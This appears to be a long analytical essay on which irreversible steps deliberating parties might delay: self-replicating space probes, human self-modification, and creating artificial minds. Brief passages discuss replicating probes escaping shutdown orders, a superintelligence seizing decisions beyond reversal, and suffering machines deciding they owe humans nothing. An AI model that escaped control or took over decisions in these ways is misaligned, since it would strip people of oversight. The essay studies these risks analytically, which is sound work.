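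Bostrom notes that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable, so a vote on how long to wait is partly a vote on who bears the harm of waiting. Waiting could also become less dangerous. Bostrom estimates that if medicine cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, people could wait fifty years with a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting would carry today.

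## Space settlement and self-replicating probes

The hundred parties can postpone settling space, because they would lose very few galaxies by waiting fifty years. Whether they need to stop one another from starting early depends mainly on how far from Earth the activity is. Satellites in low orbit can come down again. A large enough industrial project elsewhere in the solar system could put one party permanently ahead of the rest, and a probe on its way to another star may be beyond anyone's control.

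### Orbit and the solar system

A satellite in low orbit forecloses very few options. Its owner can bring it down, and if the owner refuses, atmospheric drag eventually will. Launching a million satellites would be hard to reverse, because they would take longer to remove, but it still wouldn't foreclose options. Collisions are the main exception, because fragments in higher orbits can circle for centuries and nobody has a cheap way to collect them.

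Mining an asteroid uses up that asteroid, but there are plenty of others. A head start in growth is a bigger concern. If machines use sunlight to build more machines, whoever starts first stays ahead by the same factor for as long as everyone grows at the same rate. If two parties double their equipment every year and one starts five years early, it will have 32 times as much as the other. Once its collectors catch most of the Sun's light, the other party has almost no sunlight left for growth.

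Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how fast such growth could be. In their scenario, machines take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, and each batch of collectors powers the mining of material for a larger batch. They assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy and that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material into space. They also assumed that turning the material into collectors and moving them to the right orbit takes five years, and that only half of the planet is suitable for making them. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years.

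This is an estimate of what physics allows, and it leaves some hard problems open, such as how to cool the planet's core during the work. If growth followed this pattern while a society was still deliberating, the other parties could stop the project at any time in about the first 27 years and still have most of Mercury. After that they would lose the planet within four years, and probably any chance of resisting whoever controlled the swarm. Besides physically losing Mercury, they would lose equal access to sunlight, which is an institutional loss because the owner could still share the power but nobody could make them.

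### From one launch to billions of galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when older civilisations have had so long to reach us. They worked out how humans could spread through space to show how easily aliens could have done so. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

The first requirement is a replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore think it reasonable to assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

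The Dyson swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so the probes need rockets only for braking. A better rocket lets a probe travel faster and reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carries them too far away.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch all the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
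| 80 per cent | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99 per cent | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that all of this power goes to the launchers, which waste half of it. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take about 940 to 11,400 years. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because they include only bright galaxies.

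When a probe lands in another galaxy, its copies build a second Dyson swarm, which sends probes to nearly every star in that galaxy at about the same time. Because settlement does not have to spread from star to star, two or three generations of probes are enough to reach nearly every star that humanity could ever reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They accept that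 an error of that size would make it hard to leave the small group of galaxies around our own. Slower probes could still settle the Milky Way.

### Whether anyone could catch up

After a launch, the other parties might try to send something faster. If the first probe travels at speed v₁ and the second leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂, the second catches up at a distance of

L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

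light years, with both speeds written as fractions of the speed of light. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses the same relation to work out when it is worth waiting for a faster ship. With a ten-year lead, it gives these results:

| First probe | Pursuer | Distance at which it catches up | Time since the first launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Probe at 0.9 | 11 light years | 22.5 years |
| 0.5 | Radio signal | 10 light years | 20 years |
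| 0.98 | Probe at 0.99 | 970 light years | 990 years |
| 0.98 | Radio signal | 490 light years | 500 years |

Overtaking the slower probe in flight may not be enough if other probes have already landed behind it. The slower probe can reach the nearest star about eight and a half years after launch, before the pursuer leaves, and can build more probes once it lands. Sandberg finds that settling nearby systems at a modest speed, then using their resources for faster and longer journeys, is an effective strategy.

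Pursuing probes that travel at nearly the speed of light is almost hopeless. A party that had sent such probes in every direction could have claimed millions of stars before a slightly faster rival caught up. A recall order sent ten years after launch would take another 490 years to arrive, so even a probe built to obey it would be out of control for five centuries.

Over still longer distances, a head start matters only if nobody can build a faster probe. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, going faster by about one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. A party aiming for remote galaxies may therefore do better to wait for improved technology. But dust and radiation probably set a top speed, and once everyone can reach it, a party that leaves later can't catch up.

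A party with more resources can also launch faster probes, so an early lead in resources inside the solar system could become a lead in settling other stars. Sandberg shows that if a party makes a fraction f of its material into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy for launching them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) of the speed of light. If a party uses 60 per cent of its material for probes, they travel at 0.8 of light speed. A rival with twice as much material could make the same number of probes from 30 per cent of it and launch them at about 0.95 of light speed. If the rival launched ten years later, its probes would catch up within about fifty light years.

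Because space is expanding, probes that left fast enough for a distant enough galaxy could never be caught by anyone who set out later. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the best way to prevent such escapes would be to fill most of the universe with "police probes" first. That would decide much of what the hundred parties had wanted to leave open. The nightwatchman proposal instead puts the police aboard every probe. If the parties want to forbid launches, they have to stop the probes before they take off.

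### Defending a claim

Sandberg assumes that latecomers cannot easily take a star system by force, which makes arriving first matter more. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy can threaten to burn its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up a great deal of resources and gain nothing. Distance also helps the defender, which has the power of a whole star close by. An attacker a hundred light years away sees the defences as they were a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive.

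Sandberg concedes that the threat would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources. A new colony would also have little to defend itself with. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so any view on whether attack or defence is easier is partly guesswork. But early launches are worrying either way. If defence is easier, whoever reaches a system first keeps it, and outsiders can't intervene even if the colonists are torturing people. If attack is easier, every new colony is a possible threat to the others.

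In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) explored what happens when each empty star system goes to whoever lands there first. He assumes that colonies have different values, are free to act on them, and have been spreading for a long time. In his model, a colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", most of which die on the way.

Suppose each colony at the frontier launches enough seeds for ten to survive. A more impatient colony could launch sooner or aim further and still have a few survivors, and its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Others could outrun them in the same way, until each colony founded only one new colony on average. The frontier would then be moving as fast as it could. People who would rather spend their resources on living well fall behind, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson's model also leaves large regions with unused resources behind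 the frontier, because stragglers are in a hurry to catch up.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this sort of selection needs many generations. If every colony is only two launches from home, colonists have little opportunity to drift towards speed for its own sake, and the original culture can keep more control. This is reassuring mainly to people who share that culture's values. An early launch would let competition shape the future if Hanson is right, or let the launching party shape it if Armstrong and Sandberg are right.

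Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A speaker in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, said that all humans still live on one planet or just above it, but will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate. They might therefore want to work out first what should be true for all their descendants. If so, the parties need some rules about space before anyone leaves, even if they postpone deciding what space is for.

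### The dispute over replicating probes

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarises a disagreement among astronomers and physicists in the early 1980s about whether any sensible civilisation would build replicating probes. Frank Tipler emphasised how thoroughly such probes could explore the galaxy, and concluded from their absence that there are probably no other intelligent beings. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that uncontrolled replicators could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and argued that advanced civilisations might therefore avoid building them.

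Sagan and Newman also argued, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so those that survive long enough to have the choice must be peaceful. They thought this had to be true of almost every individual, not only the average one. Hanson considered this kind of reasoning too intuitive. The hundred parties could not rely on it either, because one of them may still be reckless even though they have survived the arrival of transformative AI.

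In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) gives another reason to expect restraint. He thinks the urge to spread comes from biological evolution and will fade once minds are no longer biological. A post-biological civilisation would prefer to use its existing resources better, especially since long communication delays make a large empire inefficient. This may describe most advanced civilisations, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that for restraint to hold, it has to describe every group able to launch, unless those who want to stay at home can stop the rest. Space enthusiasts and some religious groups might already go if they could.

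In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Ellery (2025) takes a view much closer to Tipler's. He considers replicating probes a rational strategy for a civilisation that wants either knowledge or warning of its enemies, because they can explore the whole galaxy systematically. The first civilisation to expand could also choose its resources without competition. He accepts that a probe needs an AI capable enough to run it but constrained enough not to do harm.

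Ivliev proposes a compromise in which probes repair themselves but replicate only slowly and partially. Each successful probe would produce two or three more, and the launching civilisation would keep the authority to shut any of them down. The probes would still number between a million and a billion within a few million years.

That authority would be weak in practice. A probe a hundred light years away would receive a shutdown order a century late, and it might contain the fault that made the order necessary. With few generations, copying errors have fewer chances to build up, but Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest plan still uses 165 billion probes in the first wave alone. If the stop command failed in one probe in a billion, about 165 would keep running, and one might be enough to start uncontrolled replication. Sagan and Newman's warning about this therefore seems right, even if Tipler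 and Ellery are right that someone will eventually want to build the probes.

### Whether expansion makes people safer

Supporters of space settlement often say that people on many worlds would be harder to wipe out. The philosopher Torres concluded in an article for the magazine Nautilus that spreading through the universe could instead raise the probability of human annihilation. The article was inspired by *Dark Skies*, a book in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues against large-scale expansion into space.

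Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory. Settlers separated for long enough may develop into different species with little in common. No government could keep order among them, since its messages might take centuries to arrive. Each colony would then have reason to fear the others and might attack first. This resembles Thomas Hobbes's picture of life without a state, but with far more powerful weapons.

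*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that planners should consider the risk of vast suffering but calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed. It warns that people may take the sceptics too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Ćirković (2022) is much ruder in *The nutshell kings*, where he dismisses weapons that could destroy whole galaxies as bad science fiction and finds it arrogant to lecture people living centuries or millennia from now on how to behave. He also objects that worries about vast suffering depend on negative utilitarianism, the minority view that reducing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

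The last objection is too quick, because people with many other moral views would also want to prevent suffering on that scale. As for lecturing the future, an early launch would also impose a decision on later people. Ćirković's best point is that humans already have weapons that could ruin the only planet they live on. This supports eventually settling other places, perhaps first within the solar system, but not necessarily before the vote.

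A single colony might also endanger everyone without meaning to start a war. The usual example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Ćirković expects advanced civilisations to be safe from most catastrophes, but in *Against the Empire* he makes an exception for vacuum decay. If each settled star system had a one in a million chance of ever setting it off, the chance that at least one of a million independent systems would do so is 63 per cent. With a billion systems, it would be practically certain.

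This calculation assumes that someone could trigger vacuum decay, but physicists do not know whether that is possible. If it is not, a billion colonies are no more dangerous in this respect than one. The calculation also assumes that the colonies' risks are independent, and they may not be, since the colonies could all have the same safeguards. But agreeing on those safeguards before departure would be much easier than imposing them on a billion systems afterwards. The argument therefore supports delaying launches and setting conditions on them more strongly than it supports staying at home forever.

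### What people can build in 2026

The most ambitious current plans are for Earth orbit. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled AI1, a satellite designed to carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing at an altitude of about 600 kilometres. The company was preparing to ask the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million of them. It hopes to be adding computing capacity in orbit at a rate of about a gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, and at about a thousand times that rate within several years after that.

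Google, Amazon and Blue Origin have announced similar projects. In the longer term, SpaceX hopes to make solar panels on the Moon and use an electromagnetic launcher to send AI satellites into deep space. Ivliev describes these targets as commercial ambitions rather than proven engineering, and notes that chip supplies, launch rates and regulators could hinder them. Even a million AI1 satellites would provide only about 120 gigawatts of computing, which is less than a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output. The step that would threaten other parties is going from launching equipment to letting it build more of itself. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has no specific rule about this step.

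Engineers disagree about how close that step is. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) judged a fully robotic, independent factory to be beyond current technology. It proposed that astronauts supervise a factory on Mars, Mercury or the asteroids, or that people on Earth control one on the Moon. Settling the solar system this way would probably cost $500 billion or more. Four years later, Ellery called self-replication a near-term capability. AI has advanced a lot since 2021, but a factory also has to find ore, refine it and make its own electronics, and nobody has shown a machine that can do all of this in space.

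Interstellar travel is further away. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) noted that no existing system could reach even one per cent of light speed. Ellery cites a prediction that interstellar propulsion will become practical within half a century, and thinks replicating machines may come first. In that case, other parties would probably see such machines at work in the solar system before anyone could send them to another star. The 2012 paper predicts that a replicating probe will be a collection of robots and smaller craft rather than a single machine, which would also make it harder to hide. But it suggests that once the technology exists, a few idealistic individuals or groups might be willing to pay to send some probes to nearby stars.

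## Radical self-modification

Radical self-modification changes people who are taking part in the deliberation or will take part later, whereas a probe launch only puts things out of other people's reach. Most changes people make to their own bodies, even permanent ones, don't affect anyone else's options. A more radical change might, depending on what the person alters and who will later be able and willing to reverse it.

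### Three kinds of change

*Heritable human genome editing* defines its subject as altering the DNA of sperm, eggs or all the cells of an early embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The child cannot grow up with the genome she would otherwise have had, and no later treatment can undo that. Her descendants lose much less. If the edit is on one of her two copies of a gene and her partner does not carry it, each of their children has an even chance of inheriting it. With two children per couple, the number of carriers stays about the same from one generation to the next. An edit therefore becomes common only if carriers have more children than other people or if many parents choose it, whereas a self-replicating probe multiplies on its own.

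Uploading would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. Nobody can do this yet, and philosophers disagree about whether the upload would be the same person. If the scan destroys the brain and the upload is a different person, the original person has died. Even if it is the same person, they have given up a body that perhaps nobody could rebuild. The deliberation would also no longer have a fixed list of participants, because uploads could be copied and the number of people on each side may come to depend on who can afford more computers.

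People might also alter their own values or their capacity for doubt, for instance by suppressing the unease a believer feels on hearing a good counterargument. The person may be able to undo the change but no longer want to, as with the brain procedure imagined for Party 7, and everyone else loses the chance to persuade them.

### How a private change becomes a collective loss

People's free choices to be altered can move a whole society in one direction if those who are altered do not want to change back. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of the unaltered members of the hundred parties choose a procedure that makes them certain of their present views. If nobody ever changes back, the altered members are a majority by year thirty-five and make up 64 per cent by the vote in year fifty. If 10 per cent of the altered members chose to change back each year, their share would level off at about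 17 per cent.

People who modify themselves can also change who takes part in the deliberation and how much power each participant has. Most directly, they could claim a vote for every copy of themselves. Those who had given themselves much better memories or quicker minds could gain influence without extra votes by winning more arguments and doing more of the drafting.

Early users may also change what everyone else thinks is normal. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) worried in *The Future of Human Nature* that investors and competing governments were pushing genetic engineering ahead faster than public debate could follow. He objected to a statement by the German Science Foundation that artificial insemination had already crossed the Rubicon, so it was hardly realistic to expect society to turn back. Habermas accepted that this prediction might be right, but he thought that using it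 as a contribution to a moral debate would only confirm the public's fear that science and business can outrun any rules.

### Who may alter the species

Some lawyers have argued that nobody should be free to make heritable changes privately. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue that an individual scientist or company has no more right to redesign humans than to design a lethal virus. They think altering the species concerns everyone, so a body representing everyone on the planet should decide democratically whether to allow it. They saw the United Nations as the only candidate. In the meantime, they would outlaw both cloning and heritable edits, so anyone who wanted to go ahead would first have to get the law changed.

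Their draft treaty would require countries to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo that was cloned or intentionally given a heritable change, and it would not let countries join with reservations. The draft does not cover adults who alter themselves, although an adult who copied her own mind could affect the deliberation much more than one edited child could.

Annas and colleagues also argue that human rights rest on belonging to a single species, and that a new species would endanger those rights. They say altered people might see the unaltered as fit for slavery or slaughter, and the unaltered might strike first. They call this potential for genocide predictable, which is too strong. Genocide would require enough edits to create a distinct group whose members mostly had children with one another, and then enough fear on both sides to start a war. One family's edit would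 not do this, but the worry would be much harder to dismiss if millions of rich parents bought similar edits.

Their claim about who should decide is more convincing than this forecast, but it leaves open what the decision should be. A worldwide body might well vote to permit some edits. Reaching any decision would also be hard. In November 2003, after two years of debate, a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a cloning treaty, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*.

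### The authorship of an edited life

Habermas's main argument concerns the edited child rather than the species. People usually see their lives as their own work, even though their parents and teachers shaped them. They can do so because upbringing works largely through reasons, which an adult can later dispute and reject. If parents edit an embryo to suit their own preferences, the child cannot argue with the result. She may feel that somebody else shares authorship of her life. The relationship is also permanently unequal, because she can never edit her parents in return.

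Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, since we can reasonably assume that the child would agree. He does not think parents can assume this about improvements, even apparently harmless ones. For example, an excellent memory can be a curse for someone who would like to forget.

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, among others, asked Habermas why it should matter whether a person's genes came from chance or from somebody's choice. He replied that once parents can choose, a child can demand to know why they chose as they did. But he also says that an unedited child could then complain that her parents had failed to act. If so, the availability of gene editing changes family relationships even for parents who never use it, and the first clinic's decision to offer it is more than a private matter between the clinic and its customers.

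*The Future of Human Nature*, a review in Metapsychology, objects that the genome is one of many resources that shape a developing organism, not a program as Habermas's language implies. Parents who choose edits in the hope of having a musician may have a child who becomes an accountant. An edit is therefore less likely to tie a child to a particular life, though she might still resent her parents for trying.

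Habermas concedes that his argument does not apply if the affected person could painlessly undo the edit or had chosen it herself. An adult who changes only her own body would then be doing something much like cosmetic surgery.

### The right to change oneself

The best-known defence of radical self-modification appeals to morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body or leave it alone. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives this right from more familiar ones. If people have a right to live and to seek happiness, they need to be free to act, and they cannot be free if somebody else controls their bodies. Some people's idea of happiness also requires a different body. The right is negative, meaning that nobody may stop people from modifying their bodies or force them to do so, but nobody has to help them.

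Sandberg is particularly concerned about compulsory improvement. He imagines an official who wants to save money by making disabled people accept cures, including people who see their disability as part of who they are. He argues that individuals may make mistakes as often as governments do, but that a government's mistakes affect the whole society instead of one person.

Sandberg's argument is a good one for tattoos, implants and most medicine. It is weaker for copying oneself, because other people then have to live with the extra voters, and for anything that large numbers of people adopt and never reverse. Sandberg limits the argument to informed, consenting adults. He also sets aside "deliberate changes in the motivational systems of the brain" as a difficult special case, but this may be the most important case for a society that is trying to deliberate.

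Sandberg's later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, draws on work by the philosopher P. D. Hopkins. It notes that if the right to morphological freedom rests on autonomy, it cannot cover changes that undermine autonomy. Sandberg expects most people to leave their central traits alone. In a survey he cites, between 35 and 54 per cent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes or rote memory, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. This is some reassurance, although even 9 per cent would be enough to matter if they never changed back and others kept joining them.

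The bioethicist Allen Buchanan (2012), in *Better Than Human*, defends enhancement against the charge that it interferes with nature, replying that the human genome has always been unstable. A review of the book in the Washington Independent Review of Books, also titled *Better Than Human*, adds that random mutations already alter people, sometimes with serious consequences, and that evolution does a poor job. So a ban on editing would not preserve a fixed human genome for later generations to choose, because there has never been one. But this does not answer Habermas, who objects to one person deciding for another, which a random mutation does not do. He says his objection does not depend on any natural or holy order.

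In earlier work, Buchanan also assumed that everyone with the characteristics of a person has the same moral status. Under that principle, an enhanced person would have no more right to life, or to a vote, than anyone else. It is a good rule for the hundred parties to adopt before anyone has a reason to oppose it, though it would not restrain people who rejected it.

### Whether the altered person's approval is evidence

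Defenders of a change may point out that the people who made it are glad they did. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why this testimony is less helpful than it sounds. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it recommend it, but they are judging as vampires, and someone who is still human can't tell whether to trust them. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, rather than try to predict how much they would enjoy it.

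The friends' approval is evidence that the change was good only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose a procedure is equally likely to be good or bad for a person. If 90 per cent of those it benefits approve afterwards, and 30 per cent of those it harms, then one person's approval raises the probability that it was good for them from 50 to 75 per cent. One person's regret lowers it to about 13 per cent. But if the procedure makes 99 per cent of people approve of it whether or not it was good for them, their approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

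People's approval of a change they have made to themselves is worth most when the change has left alone the faculties they use to judge it. Someone with a new sense of hearing can assess it by the values she had before, but someone who has edited her values can't assess the edit that way. Reports from people who had tried a change for a month and then returned to their old selves would help, although they might remember it badly.

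Unaltered people can also misjudge self-modification. Bostrom, whom Sandberg quotes, suggests that people may be unable to recognise some very valuable ways of living until they have enhanced their ability to think about them. If he is right, a society that banned every change until unaltered people approved of it might never discover these ways of living. This is a reason to let volunteers try changes temporarily, but not to allow permanent ones.

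### Four cases

A removable implant is the easiest case. The engineer Kevin Warwick had a transponder chip implanted in 1998. According to Sandberg, certain machines came to feel like part of Warwick's body, and he felt a loss when the chip came out. But it did come out, and nobody else lost any options. Even permanent changes can leave other people's options intact. Erik Sprague, who calls himself the Lizardman, has tattooed himself, split his tongue and sharpened his teeth, and none of this limits what the hundred parties can choose. Requiring every modification to be removable would also defeat the purpose for many such people because, according to Sandberg, permanence gives these changes much of their meaning.

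An edit that descendants could undo would still be irreversible for the first child unless doctors learned to reverse it throughout her body. Even then, she could not relive her childhood without it. Her descendants could choose embryos that had not inherited the edit, or change the gene back, but they would need a record of the original edit, a working technique and permission to use it. The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted would let them choose an unedited embryo but forbid the corrective edit, because that would also be an intentional heritable change. If the original edit made descendants less curious about their origins, they might never look for it.

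Uploading a person while preserving the original is reversible for the original only if she can still act for herself. If she goes on living as before, she has given up very little and can say whether she regrets it. If her body is in cold storage, somebody has to wake her, and the upload may have a reason not to if it holds her property and speaks in her name. In both cases, the parties would have to delete the upload to restore the old list of participants, and the upload might have moral claims of its own, as a new artificial mind might. They could prevent uploads from adding votes by agreeing that a person and all her copies share one vote. This would be much easier to agree on before the first upload, because afterwards the copies would expect a say.

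A person who removes their own ability to reconsider presents the hardest case. Removing a craving for alcohol, by contrast, may leave someone freer to think about what they want, and someone who has taken a vow can still conclude that it was a mistake. Other people could restore the ability to reconsider only by operating on someone who refused, which morphological freedom forbids. Habermas's complaint about designers seems to apply here, even though the designer and the designed share a body, because the later self has to live with a decision it cannot revise.

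If one private citizen makes themselves unable to change their mind, the rest of society loses one person it might have persuaded. Tolerating that may be wiser than letting officials inspect people's brains. But suppose that in year three, fifty-one of the hundred parties favour settling space, and all their members make themselves unable to change their minds. That would decide the year-fifty vote in advance, even though nobody had broken a rule and all hundred parties would still debate.

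## Creating successor minds

If Party 7 built an artificial mind in year three, somebody could switch it off in year four. But if the mind had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for their own sake, switching it off might be as wrong as killing a person. Before year three, the other parties could have chosen a future in which nobody owed anything to artificial minds. Afterward, they could restore that option only by switching the mind off, which many of them would find unthinkable.

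### How a new mind binds other people

Creating a mind creates obligations much as having a child does. Nobody has to have a child, but once one exists, its parents must look after it, and if they fail, somebody else must. If Party 7 created ten thousand minds and then ran out of money, the other ninety-nine parties might have to pay for the electricity to keep those minds running.

Once artificial minds exist, a party that doesn't care about them can still delete them, so it loses no options. Parties that take the minds' claims seriously do lose options, which gives a reckless creator the most power over the most conscientious people. Those people may even feel obliged to preserve a machine that has no moral claims, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness and they would not want to risk killing someone.

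Storage would make the obligation easier to meet. Forethought's *Project Ideas* quotes a proposal to keep enough information about the most advanced current AIs to reconstruct them later. The parties could then switch a mind off in year four and restart it forty-six years later, after the vote, which is more like putting someone to sleep than killing them. But the mind might not want to be switched off for that long, and the parties would still have to decide whether to restart it.

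Artificial minds could also change the outcome through their numbers, a problem that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). People take about two decades to raise a new voter, but the owner of a digital mind could copy it as fast as they could find computers to run the copies. If Party 7 started with one mind and doubled the number every month, it would have 8.6 billion after 33 months, more than all the people alive today.

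The parties could deny copies their own votes, but this would not settle how much they owed the copies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds might get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. A society that sent resources wherever they did the most good might then leave very little for humans.

A superintelligence could take over the decisions without having votes or moral claims, and it would be too powerful for the other parties to reverse this. It might not be conscious, so a ban on conscious machines might not cover it. A ban on superintelligence could still allow the creation of billions of simpler minds that suffer.

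### How close such minds are

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicted that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. AI that can automate AI research would be an earlier milestone, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites independent experts whose median dates for it range from 2028 to 2033. Some prominent opponents of banning superintelligence think it is more than a few years away.

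Nobody can give comparable dates for conscious machines. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who believes conscious AI is far away and may be impossible, but thinks it unwise to dismiss the possibility. A system might be intelligent without being conscious, or conscious without being very intelligent, so minds with moral claims could arrive before superintelligence, after it or never.

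### Metzinger's moratorium

The best-known proposal to stop people from creating conscious machines comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at "synthetic phenomenology", his term for conscious experience in artificial systems, or that knowingly risks producing it. His argument has four main premises:

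1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable.
2. Conscious machines could cause an increase of this kind.
3. Nobody can calculate the risk at present, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

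One objection to the first premise, made in a 2024 review of a paper about the moratorium, is that it would also require a massive fall in the human population. Metzinger is open to this objection because he assumes that almost all people suffer more than they enjoy over their lives. If so, having a child would normally add to the world's suffering. He could reply that parents have very good reasons to have children, but people who reject his view of human life can replace the first premise with a weaker one, that nobody should create billions of beings without knowing whether their lives will be worth living. The rest of the argument works about as well with this premise.

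To support the second premise, Metzinger notes that about 108 billion people have lived and that conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans. Yet he thinks that at most a few million people, such as researchers and policymakers, would be directly responsible for what those machines experience. Companies might find suffering profitable if it motivated machines to learn faster.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (Krzanowski, 2024) argues that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. Krzanowski describes machine consciousness as a set of cognitive-like capacities, which a machine might have without feeling anything. Metzinger, however, claims only that nobody can rule out suffering in machines, and he expects that it could be very different from ours. Krzanowski's reply would be a good answer to the stronger claim that conscious machines must suffer as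 humans do, but refuting Metzinger would require showing that machines cannot suffer, or at least that the chance is tiny.

Metzinger suggests how researchers might start to reduce the uncertainty about the third premise. He proposes that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions: it is conscious, it has a conscious model of itself, it has states that it wants to end, and it cannot experience those states as mere representations, so the pain seems undeniably real and its own. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, for example by building a conscious machine with no sense of self, they could build machines that did not suffer. But they would need a way to check whether a machine met the conditions, and nobody yet has a test even for consciousness.

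The fourth premise is too strong if it applies to every large risk that nobody can calculate, because a ban on research could also have large and unpredictable effects. Metzinger's better reason for caution is that the people taking the risk are not the ones who would suffer. He distinguishes risks people accept for themselves from risks they impose on systems that might never have agreed to them.

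Metzinger's ban would last until 2050 by default, but new evidence could end it earlier or extend it. He wants governments to fund the research that could provide this evidence, though he admits that the research might produce the first suffering machine. Because the ban includes the word "knowingly", it would not cover a laboratory that sincerely believed its systems could not be conscious, which would give laboratories a reason not to look into the question.

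Metzinger also thinks that creating machines that can suffer could lead to conflict with them. They might learn to recognise suffering in others and develop a sense of their own dignity. If humans treated them as tools, the machines might conclude that they owed humans nothing.

### A ban that needs two kinds of agreement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

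The statement requires both scientific consensus and public agreement, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes an American poll, released by the institute with the statement, in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or which public has to agree, and Americans cannot consent for everyone else.

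Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That fits the first condition, on safety, but the second, on public support, goes further than any ordinary safety rule. A company must show that a new aircraft is safe before selling it, but does not have to win public support for flying.

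The AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to a statement against building superintelligence because it required proof of safety first, a condition that many people would see as a compromise. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He did not see how existing research could continue under the requirement, and he feared that enforcing the ban would take a global body with far too much power.

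The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of signing a short statement, but he did not answer Ball's practical question. Thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

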